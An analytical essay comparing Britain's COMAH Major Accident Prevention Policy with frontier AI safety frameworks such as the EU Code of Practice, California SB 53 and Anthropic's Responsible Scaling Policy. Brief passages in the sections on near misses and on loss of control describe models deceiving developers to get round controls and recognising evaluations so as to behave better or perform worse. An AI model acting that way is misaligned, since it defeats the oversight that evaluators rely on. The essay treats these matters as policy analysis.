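# The COMAH Major Accident Prevention Policy as a Model for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

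## The Major Accident Prevention Policy and the law around it

A Major Accident Prevention Policy (MAPP) is a document in which the operator of a chemical works, fuel depot, explosives store or similar site sets out its aims and principles of action for preventing major accidents, and the responsibilities of its managers. In Great Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) require a MAPP from every operator whose site holds more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. COMAH defines a major accident as an event, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from a loss of control at the site and seriously endangers people or the environment, inside or outside the site. The operator must carry out the policy through a safety management system of roles, procedures, monitoring and audits.

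Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish similar documents, called frontier AI frameworks. These are company-wide statements of how a developer assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do to limit them. As with a MAPP, the firm that creates the hazard writes the document, which addresses rare events with very large consequences. British operators have had to write MAPPs since 1999, so regulators have decades of experience with them. AI researchers mostly cite COMAH as one of several regimes built on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a given setting). No clause-by-clause comparison of the MAPP with an AI framework appears to be in print, so anyone drawing the parallel has to work from the texts.

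### From Flixborough to COMAH

On Saturday 1 June 1974 an explosion flattened the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. It killed 28 people on the site and injured another 36 there, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, and the toll would have been much higher on an ordinary working day. Nobody outside the works died, but the explosion damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to Williams (1992). The plant had been running with a modified section of pipework that nobody had pressure tested, according to a case study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The HSE also records that the people who designed and laid out the plant had not considered that a major disaster might happen in an instant.

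The government responded by setting up a committee of experts. Michael Foot, then Secretary of State for Employment, gave Parliament its proposed terms of reference that November. According to Hansard (1974), the committee was to identify the types of non-nuclear installation that could present major hazards to workers, the public or the environment, and to advise on controls "appropriate to the nature and degree of hazard". The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards produced three reports, in 1976, 1979 and 1984. According to Williams, it proposed a three-part strategy in the first: identify the hazardous installations, prevent or control accidents at them, and mitigate any that still occur. De Cort's 1994 review, *The Development of UK and European Major Hazards Legislation*, treats the committee's work as the basis of the British approach to major hazards. The strategy is still easy to see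 in COMAH, which requires operators to notify the regulator of what they hold, adopt a policy and a management system to prevent accidents, and plan for emergencies.

European law grew out of a different accident, in July 1976, when a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982, and Britain implemented it through regulations in 1984. Mitchison and Porter explain in *Guidelines on a Major Accident Prevention Policy and Safety Management System* that the European Commission later analysed the accidents member states had reported under the directive and found that management failures had contributed to more than 85 per cent of them. The second Seveso Directive, of 1996, therefore added requirements for management policies and systems, including the MAPP, and the first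 COMAH Regulations brought them into British law in 1999.

The current Regulations took effect on 1 June 2015. They implement Seveso III, the 2012 EU directive, except for its rules on land-use planning, which Britain handles through planning law. They have remained in force since Britain left the EU, with small amendments. The Environment Agency updated its enforcement policy for them, *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, in April 2026.

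### Two tiers of site

Whether COMAH applies to a site depends on the tonnage of dangerous substances there. Schedule 1 to *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* sets a lower and an upper threshold for most substances. These are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 tonnes for liquefied flammable gases such as LPG, 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes for petrol, and 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

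A hypothetical company supplies chlorine for water treatment and stores it in one-tonne drums. It has eight drums on most days but can have 18 after a delivery. The site's tier depends on the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time, so this is an 18-tonne site and falls in the lower tier. The operator must notify the competent authority of its substances, quantities, activities and surroundings (regulation 6), write a MAPP (regulation 7) and provide basic information about the site for the public (regulation 17). The competent authority is the COMAH regulator, which is HSE, or the Office for Nuclear Regulation at nuclear sites, acting jointly with an environment agency.

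Now suppose the company wins a large contract and plans to hold 30 drums. At 25 tonnes a second set of duties begins:

- a safety report, which the operator sends to the competent authority (regulations 8 to 10);
- an internal emergency plan, which the operator tests at least every three years (regulation 12);
- information for the local authority, which writes a separate plan for the area outside the fence (regulation 13);
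- safety information for every person, school and hospital in the area that an accident could affect, without their having to ask for it (regulation 18).

Because the company is choosing to expand, it must also submit the safety report and wait for the authority's conclusions before it does so.

A site can also come under COMAH without reaching the threshold for any single substance. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds up the fractions. If the total is 1 or more, COMAH applies. A store with 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10) and 10 tonnes of bromine (threshold 20) has a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which puts it in the lower tier. Its total against the upper-tier thresholds of 25 and 100 tonnes is only 0.34, too low for the upper tier. The operator does this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, so that a toxic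 gas and a flammable liquid are not simply added together.

### What regulation 7 requires

Regulation 7 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires operators to write a MAPP. HSE's *A guide to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) 2015* (2015), better known as L111, is the official commentary on it. The policy must set out the operator's overall aims and principles of action, the role and responsibility of management, and management's commitment to keep improving its control of major accident hazards. It must also be designed to ensure a high level of protection for people and the environment, and be proportionate to the hazards. Regulation 7 contains no numerical risk target and no list of accident scenarios.

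HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, an overview for operators, describes the policy as a short and simple document that summarises the safety management system and refers to operating procedures, training records, job descriptions and audit reports for detail. HSE's *Major accident prevention policies for lower-tier COMAH establishments*, an information sheet from March 1999, explains the previous Regulations but remains a good guide to proportionality. It says that operators should provide more detail where the hazards are greater, so a chlorine store can meet the duty with far less text than a refinery. It also advises that the policy should be specific to the site and signed by a senior person.

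The operator of a new site must prepare a policy a reasonable time before construction or operation starts. An operator planning a modification that will change a site's inventory must prepare one before making it. Operators of sites already under the old Regulations had until 1 June 2016, unless their existing policy was materially unchanged and still complied. If a site comes under COMAH for an outside reason, such as a new official classification of a substance it already holds, its operator has a year to prepare one.

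The operator must review its MAPP at least every five years, and sooner if there is a significant change in the quantity, nature or physical form of the dangerous substances or in the processes that use them. The five-year limit improves on the 1999 regime, under which HSE could only recommend regular review as good practice. Regulation 7 still has a gap, because an accident at the site does not by itself oblige the operator to review its MAPP, although it does oblige an upper-tier operator to review its safety report under regulation 10.

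Regulation 7 also requires the operator to "prepare and retain" the policy, but not to publish it. A lower-tier operator keeps the MAPP on file and produces it when an inspector asks. The 2015 Regulations require operators to give the public information about the site's activities, its substances and what to do in an accident, but this information does not have to include the MAPP.

### The seven elements of the safety management system

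A policy this short would achieve little alone, and regulation 7 also requires the operator to implement it through a safety management system. Under Schedule 2 to the 2015 Regulations, the system must be based on an assessment of the risks, be proportionate to the hazards and to the complexity of the organisation, and address seven matters.

| Element | What the operator must cover | At the chlorine store |
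|---|---|---|
| Organisation and personnel | Roles at every level, training, and the involvement of employees and key subcontractors | The manager names who may connect a drum, and trains the haulier's drivers too |
| Identification and evaluation of major hazards | Procedures for finding hazards in normal and abnormal operation and judging their likelihood and severity | A team works out how far gas would drift if a valve sheared off during unloading |
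| Operational control | Safe operation, maintenance, alarms and stoppages; ageing equipment and corrosion | Staff follow written steps for changing drums and inspect the pipework for corrosion |
| Management of change | Procedures for planning modifications and new installations | An engineer assesses a new type of hose before anyone fits it |
| Planning for emergencies | Identifying foreseeable emergencies; preparing, testing and reviewing plans; training everyone on site | Staff and contractors rehearse a gas release |
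| Monitoring performance | Checking compliance with the policy's objectives; reporting and investigating accidents and near misses | Staff report a gas detector that failed to sound, and managers trace the cause |
| Audit and review | Periodic assessment of the policy and the system; documented review and updating by senior management | Directors revise the policy after an audit finds training out of date |

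Mitchison and Porter describe the safety management system as a loop: agree an objective, plan how to reach it, do the work, check the outcome against the plan, and correct what went wrong. Their guidance interprets the 1996 directive, but the seven headings are the same today. It also distinguishes monitoring from audit and review, the two elements newcomers most easily confuse. Monitoring continually checks whether people are meeting the objectives and following the procedures. It is partly active (inspecting critical equipment before anything fails) and partly reactive (investigating failures, including the underlying ones). Audit and review periodically examines whether the policy and the system themselves are adequate, and Mitchison and Porter want auditors to be sufficiently independent of the unit they examine. Visits by the regulator do not relieve the operator of this work.

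They also take management of change to cover people, materials, procedures, software and outside circumstances as well as plant, including temporary and urgent changes. Flixborough shows why temporary changes are included, since the fatal pipework was a stopgap of the kind that staff at a busy site are most tempted to install without a full assessment.

Schedule 2 requires the operator's procedures to cover the reporting of near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure has failed. The procedures "could" also include safety performance indicators, such as the share of critical alarms that pass their tests, but an operator may comply without any.

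### The safety report and the general duty

Mitchison and Porter place the MAPP at the top of a hierarchy of documents in which each level explains in more detail how the operator applies the principles above, down to working instructions. A MAPP, they write, "is not a mini safety report". In the safety report, by contrast, an upper-tier operator must demonstrate that its MAPP and safety management system are in effect, that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them, and that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant are adequately safe and reliable.

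The safety report requires much more documentation. Schedule 3 to the 2015 Regulations requires an inventory of dangerous substances, accident scenarios with their probability or the conditions under which they might occur, maps or equivalent descriptions of the areas at risk, a review of past accidents with the same substances and processes, and a description of the safety equipment. With 30 tonnes, the chlorine company would have to show where a gas cloud might go and what would stop it, whereas with 18 tonnes it would only need procedures for working this out. An upper-tier operator must still write a MAPP, which HSE requires it to include in the safety report as a separate document.

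Regulation 5 underlies both documents and applies to every COMAH site, whatever its tier. It requires the operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and reduce the harm from any that happen. The operator must also show the competent authority that it has done so, even at a lower-tier site, where no safety report is required.

HSE interprets the duty to take "all measures necessary" as allowing some risk to remain, because the duty covers limiting the consequences of accidents as well as preventing them. It therefore reasons that enforcement should be proportionate. The working standard is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) for risks to people and the best available technology for risks to the environment. Under ALARP, the operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it further. Since the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v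 National Coal Board* (1949), the operator may stop only where that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Automatic shut-off valves at the chlorine store would probably pass this test easily, but rebuilding the store ten miles away to remove a very small remaining risk might not. Before doing either, the company should consider whether its customers could use a less dangerous disinfectant, because HSE's first preference is to avoid a hazard altogether. COMAH applies proportionality separately to how much the operator has to write, under regulation 7, and to how much protection it has to provide, under regulation 5.

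### The arrival of frontier AI frameworks

Frontier AI frameworks have a much shorter history. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but legislators have since taken them up. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers for their models. California went further with Senate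 Bill 53, which passed in 2025 and has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The duty to publish is the most visible difference from regulation 7, which requires a British operator to prepare, retain and implement its MAPP.

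## What the two kinds of document must contain

Schedule 2 to COMAH, *Requirements and matters to be addressed by safety management systems*, lists what an organisation that holds something dangerous should have in place. Apart from a few phrases about corrosion and storage, the list would apply to almost any hazard, so it makes a usable checklist for AI safety frameworks.

The table below applies it to three of them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments for developers of the most advanced models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the EU's AI Act. The American text is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), mentioned above (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4,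 which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so the company may cover elsewhere what the policy omits.

"Present" means a text covers the main parts of the element. "Partial" means it covers only some of them or leaves the substance to the developer. The marks are an interpretation of the wording that no regulator has endorsed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code with several company frameworks in a similar way, but it did not include COMAH and used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. References to SB 53 omit the section prefix 22757.

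| Element | COMAH, Schedule 2 | EU Code | SB 53 | Anthropic, v3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and personnel | Roles at all levels; training; involvement of staff and subcontractors, 2(a) | **Partial.** Responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation" (8.1), but staff training only on insider threats (Appendix 4.4) | **Partial.** "Internal governance practices", with no detail (.12(a)(9)) | **Partial.** A Responsible Scaling Officer and channels for reporting breaches (section 4); no training |
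| Identification and evaluation of hazards | Systematic procedures; likelihood and severity, 2(b) | **Present.** Structured identification (2.1), scenarios (2.2), estimates of probability and severity (3.4) | **Partial.** Developer defines and assesses capability thresholds (.12(a)(2)); no estimate of likelihood | **Present.** Risk Reports specify each threat and assess the risk left after mitigation (3.3) |
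| Operational control | Safe operation, maintenance, alarms, ageing equipment, 2(c) | **Present.** Safety and security measures throughout a model's life (5.1, 6.2), with tests of whether they work (Appendix 3.3) | **Partial.** Mitigations and cybersecurity (.12(a)(3), (7)); nothing on upkeep | **Present.** Filters, access controls and staged attacks on its own defences, maintained or improved over time (section 1) |
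| Management of change | Procedures for planning modifications and new installations, 2(d) | **Present.** Full reassessment before a deliberate material change reaches the market (7.6) | **Partial.** New report for a "substantially modified" model, as the developer defines it (.12(a)(6), (c)) | **Partial.** New analysis when a released model is "significantly more capable" (3.1) |
| Planning for emergencies | Plans that the operator prepares, tests and reviews; training for everyone on site, 2(e) | **Partial.** Withdrawal or recall (4.2) and a security response team (Appendix 4.5); no drills | **Partial.** "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (.12(a)(8)); no drills | **Absent.** No incident plan in sections 1 to 4 |
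| Monitoring performance | Compliance checks; investigation of accidents and near misses, 2(f) | **Present.** Monitoring after release (3.5), investigation of incidents (9.2), near misses as grounds for review (1.3) | **Partial.** Incident reports to the state (.13(c)), which include few near misses | **Partial.** Public goals with progress updates (section 2); nothing on near misses |
| Audit and review | Periodic assessment of the policy and system; documented review by senior management, 2(g) | **Present.** Assessment of adequacy and adherence at least every 12 months (1.3) | **Partial.** Review "at least once per year" (.12(b)(1)), with no stated test of adequacy | **Partial.** Internal review, and a roughly annual outside review of procedure only (section 4) |

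The Code comes closest to Schedule 2 and is sometimes stricter. Under the Code, a near miss can be grounds for reassessing a framework, whereas even an accident does not oblige a British operator to review its MAPP. SB 53 gets a partial mark in every row because it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects and to follow its own description. A developer could therefore comply by accurately describing a weak approach and following it. Schedule 2 also leaves much for the operator to decide, but regulation 5 separately requires the operator to take all measures necessary.

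The AI rules are weakest on emergency planning. Here the Code and SB 53 mostly cover what a developer tells the authorities after an incident, and neither requires a rehearsal. The operator of a chlorine store has to practise for a gas release, and a developer could similarly practise withdrawing a model from all its customers in an afternoon.

Near misses also get little coverage outside the Code. Most of the critical safety incidents that SB 53 defines involve death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's public goals are closer to the performance indicators that Schedule 2 makes optional. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways round its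 own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). It met the goal on 6 October, ahead of a January 2027 target. Unlike a performance indicator, which is tracked indefinitely, this was a one-off project.

### One row in full: management of change

Suppose the operator of the chlorine store with 18 tonnes wants to connect four drums to the pipework at once instead of one. The tonnage stays the same, but a broken joint could now empty four drums. Schedule 2 requires the operator to have a procedure for planning the modification. An engineer would work out how likely the joint is to fail and how far the gas would drift, and managers would then revise the operating instructions, the training and the emergency plan. Regulation 7 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* also requires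 the operator to review its MAPP, because the change to the process could have significant consequences for major accident hazards.

Suppose a developer releases a model in March, then in June trains it further and lets it run programs on customers' computers. The Code gives both further training and access to new tools as examples of changes that can undermine the original case for release. If these changes do undermine it, the developer must identify and analyse the risks again, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It must finish this work and update its report on the model before customers get the new version.

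Under SB 53, if the June version is "substantially modified", the developer must publish a new transparency report before or at the same time as the release. The developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a change meets that test. Anthropic's policy requires a prompt public analysis only if the new version is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has already analysed in public. A tool that gave the model more reach without making it more capable might not qualify. In that case, Anthropic would not have to cover the change until its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

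The change requirements in all three AI texts depend on someone first judging that a change is material, substantial or significant. A plant's change procedure has no such threshold, because its purpose is to find out whether a change matters. The Code partly fills this gap by having developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points, such as a change in user access or in the computing power available to a model in use. SB 53 and Anthropic's policy have no equivalent screening step for small updates.

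### The closest counterpart to a framework

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) distinguishes a developer's company-wide framework from a safety case for one system. British major hazard law makes a similar distinction between a policy and a demonstration, but makes it differently onshore and offshore.

The MAPP and the framework both commit management to an approach and leave the detail to other documents. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of a developer's processes. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for reducing risk, resembles the commitment to continuous improvement that regulation 7 requires in a MAPP. Unlike a MAPP, a framework under the Code must also define tiers of risk, outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the developer will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

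The Code's Model Report corresponds closely to the safety report. It must describe the model and its expected uses, the risks and the safeguards, much as a safety report does for a site. It must also justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. SB 53 requires much less of its transparency report, which needs to include only summaries of the developer's assessments and their results.

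Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer still to a safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four supporting claims, each of which shows only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they do not share a weakness, and setting them out separately lets a reader check whether they do. However, the report covers a whole set of models, whereas a COMAH safety report covers one site.

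Scope is also the main weakness in pairing the framework with the MAPP, because a MAPP covers a single site. Offshore oil and gas law has a better match in the "corporate major accident prevention policy", which Regulation 7 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) requires a company to write. The policy sets out the company's aims and arrangements for controlling major accident risks and how its officers, such as directors, will put them into effect. It must cover the company's installations outside the European Union as well as those in the waters that the Regulations govern. The company must implement it throughout its offshore oil and gas operations and monitor whether it works.

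The same Regulations deal with safety cases for individual installations, so offshore law has both levels that Buhl and colleagues describe. The corporate policy is therefore a better model for a frontier AI framework than the MAPP, and the safety report or offshore safety case is the model for a document about one AI system. The match is still imperfect, because an oil company knows where its platforms are and how they work when it writes its policy, whereas a framework has to cover AI systems that nobody has trained yet.

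### Tonnage, compute and revenue

SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" by computing power, rather than by tonnes of dangerous substances as COMAH does. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model has to write a framework only if its annual revenue, with its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models carry "systemic risk". The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

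SB 53 counts later training, such as fine-tuning, toward a model's total. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold of 10^26. But the law does not add different models together the way COMAH adds different substances. A developer with ten models of 9 × 10^25 operations each therefore has no frontier model, although the combined total is nine times the threshold.

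Tonnage is a good trigger because an operator can calculate it in advance and it tracks the damage an accident could do. Compute is almost as easy to calculate in advance, but it is a weaker guide to danger because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Capability, which triggers the safeguards in Anthropic's policy, tracks danger more closely, but a developer can't measure it until at least part of the training is done. California keeps compute as its trigger and has its Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account how early developers can tell that the law covers them.

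COMAH has no equivalent of the revenue test, so a family firm with 18 tonnes of chlorine needs a MAPP just as a multinational does. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Developers below the revenue threshold but above the compute threshold must still publish basic transparency reports and report critical incidents.

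### Who sets the standard

British law fixes the standard of protection. An operator judges first whether it has taken all measures necessary, but it cannot change the test that the regulator applies, which includes ALARP. A frontier developer largely sets its own standard. The Code requires signatories to proceed only if risks are "acceptable" and lets them define that term within limits. For the main risks, their risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, and their decisions must allow a safety margin. SB 53 requires thresholds but does not require the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

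Developers do change these standards, sometimes as their models approach them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra neared the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. A revision then could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company later concluded that Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

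Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the world may be less safe if careful developers pause while careless ones continue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow in practice.

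Both points have merit, and the dispute shows a difference from COMAH. A chemical operator cannot defend a leaking valve by pointing to a worse one at a rival's plant. Closing a chlorine store also removes the danger to its neighbours, whereas withdrawing one AI model does little if a similar model stays on sale. But this difference supports a common legal standard more than it supports letting each company set its own, and Anthropic favours having third parties govern all the relevant developers.

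### Risk thresholds

A common standard could be a risk threshold. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) contrast capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, with risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk.

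A calculation with invented figures shows why the added risk is hard to estimate. If 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the model adds 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 expected successes a year, or one every 25 years. Tests on volunteers might give a rough idea of the change in success rate, but not of how many groups will try. If that number could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the estimate varies a hundredfold, from 0.004 to 0.4 a year. Chemical engineers can at least draw on long records of how often valves fail. The Code requires an estimate of probability and severity for each risk, but accepts a label such as "moderate".

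Capability thresholds have also proved hard to apply. In 2024, Anthropic found that its techniques could not give confident predictions about a numerical safety margin in its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told investors it had met the current version of that threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Capability thresholds were favoured because developers could measure them more reliably than risk thresholds. That advantage shrinks as these judgements become forecasts, which weakens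 the case for giving risk thresholds a secondary role.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

COMAH deals only with physical accidents at a site. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 omits manipulation and sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The 28 deaths at Flixborough would not meet the casualty threshold without counting the injured. COMAH's definition of a major accident sets no minimum number of deaths, so an operator must also plan for smaller disasters.

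Unlike corrosion in a plant, a criminal who wants to misuse an AI model may study its safeguards, try thousands of ways round them and share whichever works. The Code therefore requires developers to test safeguards under attack, using evaluators at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the relevant criminals would be. This adapts hazard analysis to an intelligent adversary, although it relies on guessing how skilled the adversary is.

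The COMAH approach is harder to apply to loss of control, because an AI model may recognise an evaluation and behave better or perform worse than it otherwise would. Safety reports for chemical plants don't have this source of error, since a pressure vessel behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Developers who sign the Code must use methods that minimise the risk of models responding to tests in this way, but nobody can yet promise that the methods work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

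### On file or in public

A MAPP stays on file, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The Code is closer to the British approach, because the EU's AI Office sees the whole framework and the public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

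The geography of the hazard justifies some of this difference. The operator of a chlorine site can map the area a gas cloud might reach, and people in that area receive information about the site under COMAH even if they never see its MAPP. Nobody can map such an area for an AI model, so a developer has no group smaller than the public to inform.

Publication also lets outsiders follow changes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and readers can compare them. Regulation 7 gives a British operator's neighbours no right to see what has changed when the operator revises its MAPP.

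## Whether written policies change practice

It is much easier to find out what a safety policy must contain than whether it makes anyone safer. Since 1999, regulators of chemical sites have tried to find out whether these policies have an effect, and they have learned more from asking operators what they changed than from counting accidents. AI frameworks date only from 2023, so the evidence on them is mostly reviews of the texts and a few decisions companies have made publicly.

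### Accident counts in Europe

EU member states must report major accidents to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Seveso III covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43 per cent of them upper tier. The accident database lists 62 major accidents for 2019 to 2022, with 16 in 2019, 16 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 6 in 2022.

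The European Commission puts the average number of accidents at 22 a year, compared with fewer than 30 a year over 2005 to 2022, and presents the data as evidence that the directive helps to keep accidents rare. Its news article about the figures, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), adds that installations are "now operating more safely". However, 22 a year appears to be the average for all 87 events in the database, which include 24 near misses and one "other" event. The 62 major accidents average 15.5 a year. The drop to six in 2022 is also doubtful, because reports can arrive up to two years after an accident and the database leaves out cases still under investigation. The number of deaths is unclear too, because the text of the report gives 40 while its chart adds up to 24.

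The main problem is that major accidents are too rare, and better data would not solve it. At 15.5 a year, the average site would have one about every 700 years. The United Kingdom had about 940 sites in 2018, so at the same rate it would expect 1.3 major accidents a year, and about one year in four would pass without any. If a new rule halved the risk, detecting the change with reasonable confidence would take about 15 to 20 years of British figures, and by then the plants, the companies and the rules would have changed too.

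Isolating the effect of the MAPP is harder still. Every site under the directive must have one, so there is no group of similar sites without one. The MAPP was also introduced in 1999 together with the safety management system and stricter safety reports. The OECD notes that it is hard to estimate how many accidents would have happened without chemical accident rules in general, and that statistics on rare events may be unreliable.

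In the first official assessment of COMAH, after a year, HSE acknowledged that the Regulations appeared to have had no significant impact on the number of serious accidents, according to Brightmine's *COMAH Regulations leave accident rates undisturbed*. HSE still hoped for an effect in the medium term. A year was too short to judge, and many operators had not yet written the documents that were supposed to reduce serious accidents.

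### What operators told HSE

*COMAH Safety Report Regime* (Thomas, 2003) describes the different approach HSE tried next. COMAH had brought about 120 sites into the upper tier for the first time, and their safety reports were due in February 2002. HSE planned to compare them with sites that already had upper-tier duties under the previous rules and with lower-tier sites. It focused on sites just above and just below the threshold because they would have the most in common with the new upper-tier sites. An outside contractor surveyed the operators so that they could speak freely, and HSE's audit team questioned about 45 inspectors. HSE also collected accident and enforcement records going back to 1996.

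HSE's *Safety report regime* draws on 43 interviews and a survey of operators at 303 sites, half of which replied, including two-thirds of the newcomers. Ninety per cent of sites had changed their arrangements for major accident hazards because of COMAH, and 55 per cent said that without COMAH the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer. Writing a safety report helped operators see what needed changing, but it could also delay the changes. The cost to industry was significant, and the researchers thought value for money was "finely balanced".

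This is fairly good evidence that COMAH changed what operators did. It is weaker evidence that the changes made sites safer, because operators were reporting on themselves and those who had changed little may have been less likely to reply. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of the MAPP, because the lower-tier sites in the comparison also had to write one. Any difference between the groups would reflect the safety report and the other upper-tier duties.

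Later official work has not filled this gap. HSE's *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999* set out to estimate costs and benefits and explicitly did not explore why some sites performed better than others. The 2015 Regulations require HSE to review them after five years. According to HSE's *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)*, the evidence included a 10-to-15-minute survey of operators and emergency planners, which again relies on what people say about their own work.

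### Buncefield

The Buncefield explosion of 2005 shows how much a site's practice can differ from its documents. Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron, operated an upper-tier fuel depot at Buncefield, on the edge of Hemel Hempstead. HOSL had a safety report, a safety management system and independent audits. *Buncefield*, an account of the underlying causes by the regulator, the Competent Authority, explains why these did not prevent the accident.

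On the evening of Saturday 10 December, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912. At 3.05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. The gauge's alarms depended on the same reading and stayed silent. A separate high-level switch should have shut the pipeline valves automatically, but it also failed. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5.37, and a cloud of vapour grew to about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 6.01, when someone pressed the fire alarm and started the firewater pump, which probably produced the spark. The fire lasted five days, and more than 40 people were injured. Nobody died, but the nearby industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

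The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck. The switch had a test lever that could drop and disable the switch unless a padlock held it in place. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which seems to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, left it off.

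HOSL's safety report described a better-run site than the real one. It required a management of change exercise before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when a new switch was fitted to Tank 912 in 2004. It also said that risk assessments had informed a critical review of the list of safety-critical parts, but the list had no fundamental rationale. A contractor wrote the report. HOSL's board, which met twice a year and had no employees under it, never scrutinised it. Auditors checked whether systems existed but did not test whether they were any good or whether staff used them.

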